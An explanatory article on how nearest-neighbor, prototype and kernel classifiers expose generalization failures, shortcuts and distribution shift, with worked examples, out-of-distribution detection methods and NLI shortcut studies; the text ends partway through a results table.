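# What nearest-neighbor, prototype and kernel models reveal about generalization failures

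## How predictions from stored examples work

Nearest-neighbor, prototype and kernel models are machine-learning models that predict by comparing a new input with examples whose answers are already known. For example, such a model can forecast a baseball player's next season from the records of similar players, or decide that a photograph shows a cow because the most similar stored photographs show cows. Since the prediction is a sum over known cases, anyone who finds a wrong answer can look up the cases that produced it.

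The idea of predicting from stored examples dates back at least to the early 11th century, when the scholar Alhazen used it in the *Book of Optics* to explain how people recognize what they see (Chen and Shah, 2018, *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*). His version allowed for giving no answer when a new object was too unlike everything seen before. Fix and Hodges gave the method its modern form in 1951, and in 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, given enough data, its error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could reach. Guarantees like theirs assume that new inputs come from the same source as the stored ones, and many failures in practice occur when that assumption doesn't hold.

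### Generalization failures and shortcuts

A generalization failure occurs when a model that does well on its training data errs on new inputs it was meant to handle. The model has usually still generalized in some way, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned to sort the pictures by location.

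Location was a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter. Researchers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the data held back from training. This test cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works just as well on the held-back data.

A distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, exposes failures to generalize. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect of one using photographs from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to record wildlife. They trained an image classifier on photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at those sites and at nine new sites in the same region. The error rate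 was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each photograph to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites, so the scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the increase.

The standard illustration of a shortcut comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can get low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. This is a thought experiment, but Beery and colleagues give matching examples with real photographs. A commercial labeling service recognized a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99, but it missed one cow on a beach and labeled another only as "mammal".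 *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests a remedy for text classifiers by building training sets in which the strength of the shortcut varies, since the method can discard only correlations that change from one training set to another.

### Three formulas

Every model that compares inputs needs a way to measure how similar they are. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, so modern versions usually pass each input through a neural network and compare the resulting vectors, called embeddings. Inputs whose embeddings are close together count as similar.

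The k-nearest neighbors method (k-NN) predicts by a vote among the k stored examples closest to the input. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, divide it into two stages, finding the neighbors and then using them to pick a class. For the search they add up the differences between the new input x and a stored example xᵢ, feature by feature, each with its own weight:

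d(x, xᵢ) = w₁·|x₁ − xᵢ₁| + w₂·|x₂ − xᵢ₂| + …

For the vote, Lenz, Bollaert and Cornelis (2023), in *A unified weighting framework for evaluating nearest neighbour classification*, give a general form in which neighbor i casts a vote of size sᵢ:

score(C) = (sum of sᵢ over the neighbors labeled C) / (sum of sᵢ over all k neighbors)

With every sᵢ equal to 1 this is a plain majority vote. With sᵢ = 1/dᵢ, closer neighbors count for more.

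Both stages involve choices that the data do not determine. Cunningham and Delany give an example in which the nearest neighbor of (1,1) depends on how distance is measured. The point (5,1) is 4 units away on any of the common distance measures. The point (4,4) is 6 units away if one adds the differences along the two axes, and 4.24 in a straight line, so (5,1) is nearer. If one instead cubes the differences, adds them and takes the cube root, (4,4) is only 3.78 units away and becomes the nearer neighbor.

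Researchers have disagreed about whether closer neighbors' votes should count more, as Lenz and colleagues recount. Dudani reported in the 1970s that weighting votes by distance reduced errors. Bailey and Jain attributed the improvement to Dudani's counting every tied vote as an error, and proved that with unlimited data no weighting beats the unweighted vote. Macleod and colleagues replied that some weightings do beat it on finite data. Their reply matters more for diagnosing actual errors, because real datasets are finite.

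Prototype models replace the individual examples with a representative of each class. In the version of Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, the prototype of class j is the average embedding of its nⱼ examples, where z(x) is the embedding of x:

cⱼ = (1/nⱼ) · Σ z(xᵢ), summed over the examples of class j

The model then turns distances into probabilities, with the nearest prototype getting the largest:

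p(class j | x) = exp(−d(z(x), cⱼ)) / Σₘ exp(−d(z(x), cₘ))

Part-prototype networks apply prototypes to patches of an image, with a learned vector for a part such as a wing. A result from Snell and colleagues suggests how much the embedding matters. On a benchmark with five unfamiliar classes and one stored example of each, nearest neighbors on the features of an ordinary classifier reached 28.86% accuracy, while the prototypical network reached 49.42%. When a class has one example, that example is the prototype, so both methods choose the class of the nearest example. The 20-point gap therefore comes from the embedding and the distance measure.

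A kernel is a function K that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel model computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

over all training examples. With two classes, the sign of f(x) gives the answer. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width σ. Training fits the coefficients aᵢ. That the answer takes the form of a sum over training examples is a theorem, the representer theorem, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states and proves: in the space of functions that a kernel defines, any function that minimizes a training loss plus a penalty on its own size can be written this way. The search may range over infinitely many dimensions, and the solution still needs only one coefficient per training example.

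### Four parts to inspect

The three formulas are closely related. Chen and Shah describe both nearest-neighbor and kernel classifiers as weighted votes in which each training example votes for its own label. In k-NN, the k closest examples get equal weight and the rest get zero, while in a kernel classifier the weight decreases with distance. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) shows that prototype classifiers can be written in a similar form. A kernel is a dot product between embeddings, and the dot product of an input with a class average equals the average of its dot products with the members of the class. Choosing the nearer of two class averages is therefore also a kernel sum, plus a constant, in which each example has weight 1/n, where n is the size of its class.

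So each model has the same four parts, and someone can examine them separately.

| Part | k-NN | Class-mean prototypes | Kernel sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | All training examples | The class averages, and the examples behind them | Training examples with nonzero aᵢ |
| Labels | The class of each neighbor | The class each average stands for | Built into aᵢ, usually as its sign |
| Similarity measure | Distance between inputs or embeddings | Distance from the input to each average | K |
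| Weights | Equal or by distance for the k nearest, zero for the rest | 1/n within each class | The size of aᵢ |

A prediction can go wrong because no stored case resembles the input, because a case has the wrong label, because the similarity measure rates the wrong cases as similar, or because the right cases are present but get too little weight. Diagnosis depends on being able to trace a particular error to one of these causes. Chen and Shah recommend a version of this to practitioners. They suggest looking up the neighbors of each misclassified validation example and asking why their labels tend to be wrong for it, which often gives clues to a better feature space or distance. This is harder when a neural network supplies the embedding, because the similarity measure then includes the whole network, and one can see which cases are close to the input but not why.

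The weights of a deep network offer no comparable list. Training adjusts every weight slightly for each batch of examples and stores none of the examples, so each weight reflects very many examples and can't be traced to any particular one. Pedro Domingos proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that a list exists in principle, because a network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small corrective steps, is approximately a kernel sum over its training examples. But the kernel compares two inputs by how the network's output on each responds to changes in the weights, accumulated over the whole path the weights took in training. The coefficients are also averages over that path, so someone who has only the finished weights cannot write down the sum.

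In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) kept a trained language model's embeddings but replaced its final layer with k-NN or another transparent classifier. Accuracy stayed largely comparable. With k-NN, the neighbors are a faithful explanation of each prediction because the classifier computed the prediction from them. However, they explain only the new classifier, which does not always agree with the original network.

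### A cow on sand

To illustrate the diagnosis, suppose a model stores six animals, each described by two coordinates. The first scores body shape, from 0 for cow-like to 5 for camel-like, and the second scores background, from 0 for pasture to 5 for sand. The three cows are at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and the three camels are at (4,4), (4,5) and (5,4). The new input is a cow on sand at (1,5).

With k = 3 and straight-line distance, the nearest stored animals are the camel at (4,5), 3.00 away, the camel at (4,4), 3.16 away, and the cow at (1,1), 4.00 away. The vote is 2 to 1 for camel. The new animal has exactly the body shape of two stored cows, but their backgrounds differ so much from its own that two camels are closer.

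Multiplying the background axis by 0.25 makes a step in background count a quarter as much as a step in shape. The three cows are then 1.00, 1.25 and 1.60 away, while the nearest camel is still 3.00 away, so all three nearest neighbors are cows. Any factor below about 0.61 would have changed the outcome of the vote.

Alternatively, we can leave the axes unchanged and store one more example, a cow on sand at (1,4). It is 1.00 away and becomes the nearest neighbor, but the next two are the same camels, so an unweighted vote still gives camel, 2 to 1. If each vote is weighted by the inverse of the neighbor's distance, the cow contributes 1/1.00 = 1.00 and the camels contribute 1/3.00 + 1/3.16 = 0.65, so the prediction is cow.

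The table shows the other two models applied to the same points, with the figure for cow first in each pair. The kernel column uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 and coefficients of +1 for cows and −1 for camels. It lists the total for each class before the camel total is subtracted from the cow total. The class-average column lists distances, so the model predicts the class with the smaller figure.

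| | Plain vote, k = 3 | Inverse-distance vote, k = 3 | Nearest class average | Kernel sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | Camel (1 to 2) | Camel (0.25 to 0.65) | Camel (4.68 to 3.40) | Camel (0.22 to 0.73) |
| Background × 0.25 | Cow (3 to 0) | Cow (2.42 to 0) | Cow (1.21 to 3.34) | Cow (2.43 to 0.78) |
| Cow added at (1,4) | Camel (1 to 2) | Cow (1.00 to 0.65) | Camel (3.76 to 3.40) | Cow (1.10 to 0.73) |

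All four rules make the same mistake on the original data, but they respond differently to the added cow. In the class average, the one cow on sand is averaged with three on pasture, so the average background moves from 0.33 to 1.25, still far from 5. The kernel sum needs no change of weighting because its weights already decrease with distance.

The same error can therefore be described as a missing case, a bad distance measure or a bad weighting. Storing two cows at (1,4) instead of one would correct every column, which supports the first description. Shrinking the background axis would also correct every column, without new data, which supports the second. Weighting is a weaker explanation, because an inverse-distance vote on the original six animals still gives camel. It is at fault only when a useful case is stored but outvoted. Wrong labels can also cause errors. If the animal at (4,5)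 had been a cow mislabeled as a camel, correcting the label would have changed the plain vote to cow too.

Choosing among these descriptions requires knowledge of the task and evidence from further errors, because the arithmetic is consistent with all of them. Background does not make an animal a cow, so the background axis may have too much weight. But where two species live in different habitats, shrinking that axis would discard useful evidence. If adding photographs of cows on sand corrects the errors on sand but cows on snow are still misclassified, the fault is more likely in the distance measure than in the stored examples.

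## Distance to the training data and unfamiliar inputs

When a case is missing from the stored examples, the nearest stored example is often unusually far away. In the cow-on-sand example, each of the six stored animals has another 1.00 away, while the new cow's nearest neighbor is 3.00 away. Even without labels, these distances give a reason to distrust the prediction. How strong that reason is depends on why a close neighbor helps, which the proof of Cover and Hart's bound explains.

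### Why a close neighbor helps

Let R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, and let R be the error rate of 1-NN, which copies the label of the single nearest example, with unlimited data. The exact form of the bound is

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

If the best possible classifier errs on 5% of inputs, 1-NN errs on at most 9.5%.

To see where the bound comes from, suppose that 90% of the animals at some point x are cows. The best rule predicts "cow" and errs 10% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbor lies practically at x too, so its label and the new animal's label are independent draws from the same 90–10 mixture. 1-NN errs when the two labels differ, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In general, if the best rule errs with probability r at a point, 1-NN errs there with probability 2r(1 − r). Averaging this over all points gives at most 2R*(1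 − R*), because the average of r is R* and the average of r² is at least R*².

Cover and Hart assumed some conditions on the distribution of the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs that hold for every distribution, as long as all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from it. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a term to the upper bound for a finite set of examples.

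The argument relies on two assumptions that a distribution shift can break. First, it assumes that the nearest neighbor gets arbitrarily close to the input as the training set grows. If the source of the training data never produces cows on sand, more photographs from that source will not bring the neighbor arbitrarily close to a photograph of one. Second, it assumes that the label probabilities at x are the same in training and in use. Suppose animals of ambiguous shape on sand were mostly camels at the training sites but are mostly cows at a new site. The nearest neighbor can then be arbitrarily close and still have the wrong label, so distance can reveal only a failure of the first assumption.

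### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbors to check how well the training data support a network's prediction. Their method works on a network that has already finished training:

1. Run every training example through the network and store the output of each layer.
2. For a new input x, find the 75 training examples at each layer whose outputs are most similar to its own, judged by the angle between the vectors.
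3. For each candidate class j, count the neighbors, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
4. Compare the count with those of a calibration set, which consists of 750 or 850 labeled inputs that the network did not train on. Let pⱼ(x) be the share of calibration inputs whose nonconformity, computed for their own correct label, is at least α(x, j).

The method predicts the class with the largest pⱼ, and that value is the credibility of the prediction. Suppose a network with four layers is given a handwritten digit, and 240 of the 300 neighbors are sevens while 60 are ones. The nonconformity is 60 for "seven" and 240 for "one". If 150 of 750 calibration inputs have a nonconformity of 60 or more, and 15 have 240 or more, then pⱼ is 0.20 for "seven" and 0.02 for "one". The method predicts "seven" with a credibility of 0.20.

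Replacing the network's own decision with this one hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits and from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographed house numbers. On unfamiliar inputs, however, credibility was lower than the probability that the network's ordinary output gave its chosen class. When Papernot and McDaniel showed the digit model pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6% and the network's probability averaged 33%. For the house-number model shown pictures of animals and objects, the averages were 15% and 52%. On test images rotated by 45 degrees, they were 9% and 31% for the digit model and 18% and 33% for the house-number model.

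These pairs of numbers are on different scales. Credibility is a rank among calibration inputs, so many ordinary inputs have low credibility too, and we can't tell from the averages how many strange inputs a given cutoff would catch. But because credibility is a rank, a rule that rejects everything below 6% credibility is guaranteed to reject at most about 6% of familiar inputs.

The method uses distance only to find the neighbors. An input could therefore be very far from all the training data and still get high credibility, as long as its neighbors at every layer had the same label.

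### Distance to the k-th neighbor

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses distance, without labels, to detect inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. The method takes an input's embedding from the layer just before the network's output, scales it to length 1, and measures its straight-line distance to the embedding of every training example, scaled in the same way. It flags the input if the distance to the k-th nearest embedding exceeds a threshold. The threshold is typically set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass, so choosing it requires no examples of unfamiliar ones.

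The distance rₖ from an input to its kth nearest training example can be used to estimate how densely the training data fill that part of the space. Since k of the n examples lie within rₖ, the density there is roughly k/n divided by the volume of a ball of that radius. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding rₖ is equivalent to thresholding the estimated probability that the input is familiar. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere the training data are sparse.

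The main comparison was with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class average and gives less weight to deviations in directions where the class varies a lot. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted at the 95% threshold, averaged over several test sets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has over a million in 1,000 classes. Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of images from the same class.

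| Network | k-th neighbor | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 29.15 | 37.94 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 11.07 | 16.52 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 54.68 | 87.43 |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | 38.47 | 63.24 |

The averages combine very different results. The best ImageNet network accepted 15.55% of close-up textures as familiar, but 59.15% of photographs from a collection of places. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 was also essential, since leaving it out raised the error on ImageNet by about 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so without scaling, familiar images can look isolated.

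By 2026 the k-th neighbor distance had become a standard method, either a component of newer detectors or a baseline for them to beat. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) adopts it with the same scaling and threshold rule. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a version that averages the distances to all k neighbors, which Sun and colleagues had found to perform about equally well. The k-th neighbor distance is no longer clearly the best choice, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) favors a multi-scale form of Mahalanobis distance.

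*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) points out that memory is a practical limit. For ImageNet, 1.28 million embeddings of 2,048 numbers each take up about 5 gigabytes even at reduced precision. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training data did nearly as well as all of it, accepting 39.18% of unfamiliar images compared with 38.47% for the full set.

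The same 2026 paper describes a variant called the Trust Score, which also uses the labels. It divides the distance to the nearest example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. For the cow on sand, which the model classifies as a camel, the score is 4.00/3.00 = 1.33. An ordinary cow on pasture at (0,1) would score 5.00/1.00 = 5. The cow on sand is far from the training examples, and its low score indicates that it is also not much closer to the predicted class than to another class.

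### Comparing a prediction with typical predictions

We can tell from a large distance that an input is unusual, but not in what respect. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) address this with PCX, a method that compares how the network reached a prediction with how it usually reaches predictions of that class.

PCX treats each neuron in a layer as a concept, such as feathers or the color red. Working backward from the output, it computes how much each concept contributed to the prediction, which gives a vector ν of relevance scores. It does this for all training images of a class and fits a mixture of several Gaussian distributions to the results. The center μᵢ of each Gaussian is a prototype. One flamingo prototype, for instance, represents birds standing in water. The score of a new prediction is its log-likelihood under the mixture for its class,

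L(ν) = log Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

where λᵢ is the share of the class that belongs to prototype i, and Σᵢ describes how predictions vary around it. A low score marks the prediction as unusual, and the difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts contributed more or less than normal. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' examples, a flamingo prediction was slightly unusual because water contributed more than it typically does and redness contributed less.

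Dreyer and colleagues tested how well the score separates images of one animal class from images of related classes, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. Across three network designs, the score reached 70.9, 78.8 and 82.8 when computed from contributions, but only 55.8, 60.8 and 60.2 when computed from average activations. For networks trained to recognize bird species, PCX also detected unrelated images better than the established methods in the comparison, averaging 98.0 against 92.0 for the network's own top probability and 80.8 for Mahalanobis distance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a method based on raw class scores did slightly better than PCX.

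PCX failed to flag one unfamiliar input, a blurry picture that a network trained on ImageNet labeled "Windsor tie". Many training images of ties had low resolution, so the network had learned to use blur as one of its concepts for recognizing a tie. The picture was therefore close to a prototype, and PCX accepted the prediction as typical. The comparison exposed the fault only because a person could see which concept the picture and the prototype shared.

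### Where distance misleads

In the blurry picture example, the embedding maps a strange input onto a familiar one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this problem is built into the approach, because a classifier is trained to separate its training classes from each other, not from everything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with a score of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training task had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

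Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much of the problem any distance could solve. Real detectors are never trained this way. The classifier still made errors on difficult test sets, and its error was over 5% even for the largest model they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is somewhat too strong, because k-NN can draw curved boundaries, and these might separate embeddings that a flat boundary cannot. But no distance can separate the two groups where their embeddings overlap.

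An attacker can deliberately alter an image so that a layer's output matches that of an image from another class. Papernot and McDaniel did this to test images, targeting the first layer their method examined. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, but many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people.

Another problem is that distances between points can become nearly equal when there are many dimensions. The squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If m coordinates vary independently, the sum grows in proportion to m but its standard deviation grows only with √m, so distances vary less relative to their average. For points scattered uniformly in a cube, the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.59/√m times the average distance. That is 6% for 100 coordinates and 1.3% for 2,048, the length of the ImageNet embeddings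 above. The coordinates of real embeddings are not independent, so their distances vary more than this, but irrelevant coordinates still make the distances less useful.

For example, after the background axis is shrunk, the cow on sand has a squared distance of 1.00 to the nearest cow and 9.00 to the nearest camel. If every animal is given 1,000 more coordinates unrelated to species, each a random number between 0 and 1, these add about 167 to both squared distances. The difference between the two additions is random, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the camel will end up nearer than that cow about one time in six.

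Li and colleagues measured a similar effect in real networks. When they kept only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images, Mahalanobis distance scored more than 10 percentage points higher on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, so the method can't be used in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images also made detection worse on others.

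High dimensions also produce hubs, stored examples that are among the nearest neighbors of many inputs. If the data are centered on zero, the average squared distance from a point x to the other points is ‖x‖² plus a constant. Points near the center are therefore slightly closer to the other points on average, and when all distances are nearly equal, this slight advantage puts them on many neighbor lists. Scaling every embedding to length 1 removes the advantage if the embeddings are centered on zero. Otherwise, the examples closest to the average direction keep it. A mislabeled hub can affect many predictions. But finding a hub among an input's neighbors is weak evidence about why that particular prediction failed, because the hub would probably have been there anyway.

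### Far from the data but still correct

An input's distance to the training data would be most useful if accuracy depended mainly on having a close neighbor. Researchers could test this with CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images collected from the web. CLIP recognizes sketches and other artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes much better than models trained on ImageNet do. Researchers took this as a sign that it copes well with distribution shift, but the reason might be that its training data contains similar sketches.

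In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first confirmed that CLIP is more accurate on test images that are closer to a training image. They measured similarity by the angle between embeddings, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the test sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training data.

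They then removed each test sketch's close neighbors from the training data, meaning every web image more similar to the sketch than its nearest match in ImageNet's training set. The remaining images were about as unlike the test sketches as ImageNet is. The procedure removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and a CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.78% on sketches instead of 50.21%. Applying it to a broader set of renditions removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.48%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right, so close neighbors explained about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

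*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, changed the interpretation of the first study's results. It found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of that study's pruned training sets, more than ten million, were still renditions. This is because deleting the web images most similar to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of other animals and objects in place. When CLIP was trained on 57 million natural images with the renditions filtered out, it classified 17.81% of test renditions correctly, compared with 39.58% for a model trained on a random sample of the same size that included renditions. On natural images, the model trained without renditions was slightly better, at 39.72% against 36.99%.

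So CLIP needed training examples of the style, but they did not have to be close neighbors of the test images. Training shapes the embedding, so sketches of cats in the training data can improve the embedding of a sketch of a dog without being among its nearest neighbors. An error may occur because the training data lack a whole kind of image, and the distance to the single nearest example is a poor measure of whether they cover that kind.

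For individual sketches, distance to the training data is also only loosely connected to correctness. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches without a close neighbor correctly, which is far above chance with 1,000 classes, and misclassified about 31% of those that had near-duplicates in its training data.

Accuracy also differs greatly between kinds of unfamiliar image. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Karania and Maul, 2026) computed class-average prototypes from five labeled examples per class, using a network trained on ImageNet and left unchanged. With five classes to choose from, accuracy was 98.34% on everyday photographs, 82.76% on satellite images and about 39% on skin lesions. Satellite images and skin lesions both look very different from everyday photographs, but the network's embedding separated the satellite classes fairly well and the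 skin lesion classes poorly.

Rejecting every distant input would therefore discard many correct answers. Li and colleagues note that users normally want a model to work on medical images from a new hospital, not merely flag them as different. The two goals can conflict. When the researchers trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a large set of unfamiliar images, it got better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on altered versions of the classes it was trained on fell by more than 10%.

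## Wrong labels and shared shortcuts among the neighbors

Many misclassified inputs lie close to the training data, so distance can't be used to flag them. Their neighbors can still help explain the error, because we can check the neighbors' labels and what they share with the input.

### Three patterns

Sometimes one of the listed neighbors has a label that looks wrong. If the model copies the label of the nearest example, that one label can cause the error. If several neighbors vote, it matters only when the vote is close, so the first check is to correct the label and recount. The second is to find out how the label was assigned, because it may be right. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found beats in a collection of heartbeat recordings that looked extremely similar but had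 different labels, perhaps because the physicians who labeled them had also seen the beats before and after. The model was given each beat alone, so it lacked that context, and correcting the labels would not have supplied it.

A split vote suggests that the input lies near a boundary between classes. If an expert also finds the input ambiguous, the split reflects the difficulty of the task, but if the expert can easily tell the classes apart, the embedding probably lacks a feature that the expert uses. A split can also arise because the correct class is rare. A class with only ten similar training examples can supply at most ten of 50 neighbors, however well they match. Counting the training examples in each class and checking whether the outvoted neighbors are the closest ones can help identify this cause.

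Neighbors that agree on the wrong label and share an irrelevant feature suggest a shortcut. This pattern needs the most checking, because any small group of examples has many features in common. One check is to change only the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes. When Suresh and colleagues erased the inner rings from a drawing of an onion, almost all of its neighbors became blueberries, which suggests that the model had learned to associate inner rings with onions. A single edited input can't show how common the problem is, so another check is to compare accuracy on many inputs with and without the feature.

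### Color words and "not"

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, looked for shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that turn text into vectors. The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

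After training each model on the task, they ran every training pair through it and stored the last-layer vector that summarizes the pair. They rescaled each coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a new pair, they found the k stored vectors with the smallest squared distances dᵢ and gave neighbor i a vote of

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how much a neighbor's closeness affects its vote. Suppose three neighbors have squared distances of 1, 2 and 2. With T = 1, the nearest gets a weight of 0.58 and outvotes the other two even if they agree. With T = 10, its weight is only 0.36, so it loses if they agree. The vote replaces the model's prediction only when the model's top probability is at or below a threshold.

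Rajani and colleagues trained on 1,666 pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset for the task. For comparison, they also trained on an augmented set of 8,330 pairs from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). Kaushik and his coauthors asked people to revise each pair to fit a different label, while keeping it coherent and changing no more than necessary. Features that stay the same when the label changes, such as the color of a shirt, should then stop predicting the label.

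In one validation pair, the premise describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. The premise entails the hypothesis, but BERT trained on the original pairs predicted a contradiction. Its four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and all four premises mentioned colors. To check whether colors mattered, Rajani and colleagues used LIME, a tool that alters the input many times and uses the resulting predictions to estimate how much each word contributed. LIME ranked the color words among the most important. After training on the augmented set, BERT classified the pair correctly and no longer relied on the color words.

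The method returns only a list of examples, so people had to spot the colors themselves. A reader could just as well have noticed that all four premises describe what someone is wearing. LIME helps to choose between such readings because it scores each word separately. However, the scores cover only this one pair, and Rajani and colleagues don't report accuracy for pairs with and without color words.

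The evidence is better for a second shortcut, introduced by the augmentation, that links "not" to contradiction. In another pair, the hypothesis was that one man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not, and the correct label was neutral. When BERT was trained on the original data, it classified the pair correctly, and three of the four nearest neighbors were neutral. When it was trained on the augmented data, it predicted contradiction. All four nearest hypotheses now contained "not", and three of the four pairs were labeled contradiction. The fourth was labeled entailment, but wrongly, because its premise described people looking at things under microscopes and its hypothesis denied that they were. With that label corrected, all four neighbors would have supported the wrong prediction.

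Rajani and colleagues report that "not" appeared in about 37% of the original training examples and 60% of the augmented ones. These frequencies don't show which label the word was associated with, but BERT's accuracy on entailments containing negation fell by 10% after augmentation. LIME also gave "not" the highest weight in the misclassified pair.

The first example complicates this account. After augmentation, the jumping man's four nearest neighbors also had negated hypotheses, and all were entailments. One paired a premise about two boys playing ball with the hypothesis that they are not dancing. BERT seems to have grouped pairs partly by negation without always treating it as a sign of contradiction. The neighbors of a correct prediction can evidently share a suspicious feature too, so it makes sense to inspect some correct predictions as well as the errors.

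Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found the same shortcut without using neighbors. They compared RoBERTa models trained on equal numbers of original and augmented examples, so the size of the training set could not explain the difference. Contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with a negation, and the revisions increased its share. On two sets of test pairs designed to counter this shortcut, augmentation lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% and from 63.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy probably fell because inserting "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction, and if many people choose the same edit, a model can learn to rely on it and neglect other evidence. Joshi and He also found that the revisions strengthened the link between entailment and sentences that share most of their words,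 whereas Rajani and colleagues had concluded that augmentation helps against that shortcut.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes a method that highlights the relevant words in each retrieved training example, which can make a shared feature easier to spot. For the input "yo! that's sick", it might retrieve "shut up!" and highlight the exclamation mark. In a small user study, the method worked better than either highlighting words in the input or listing training examples.

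### Removing neighbors and voting with them

Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the examples they retrieved affected the model's performance. They counted how often each training pair appeared among the 16 nearest neighbors of other training pairs, removed the 10% that appeared most often, and retrained BERT from scratch. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number of pairs at random. Removing 30% lowered performance by another 6%, compared with 4% for random removal.

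Examples that are retrieved often are therefore more useful to the model than average ones. Rajani and colleagues infer that a prediction for a specific input is closely related to its neighbors. But they removed examples that were neighbors of many inputs and measured overall performance, so their test does not show whether the neighbors of a particular input cause the network's prediction for it.

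Letting the neighbors vote on low-confidence inputs improved accuracy only slightly in most cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. ANLI consists of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, and HANS of pairs built from templates so that overlapping words are misleading.

| Test set | BERT | BERT with k-NN | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original | 75.7 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
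| SNLI, augmented | 70.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
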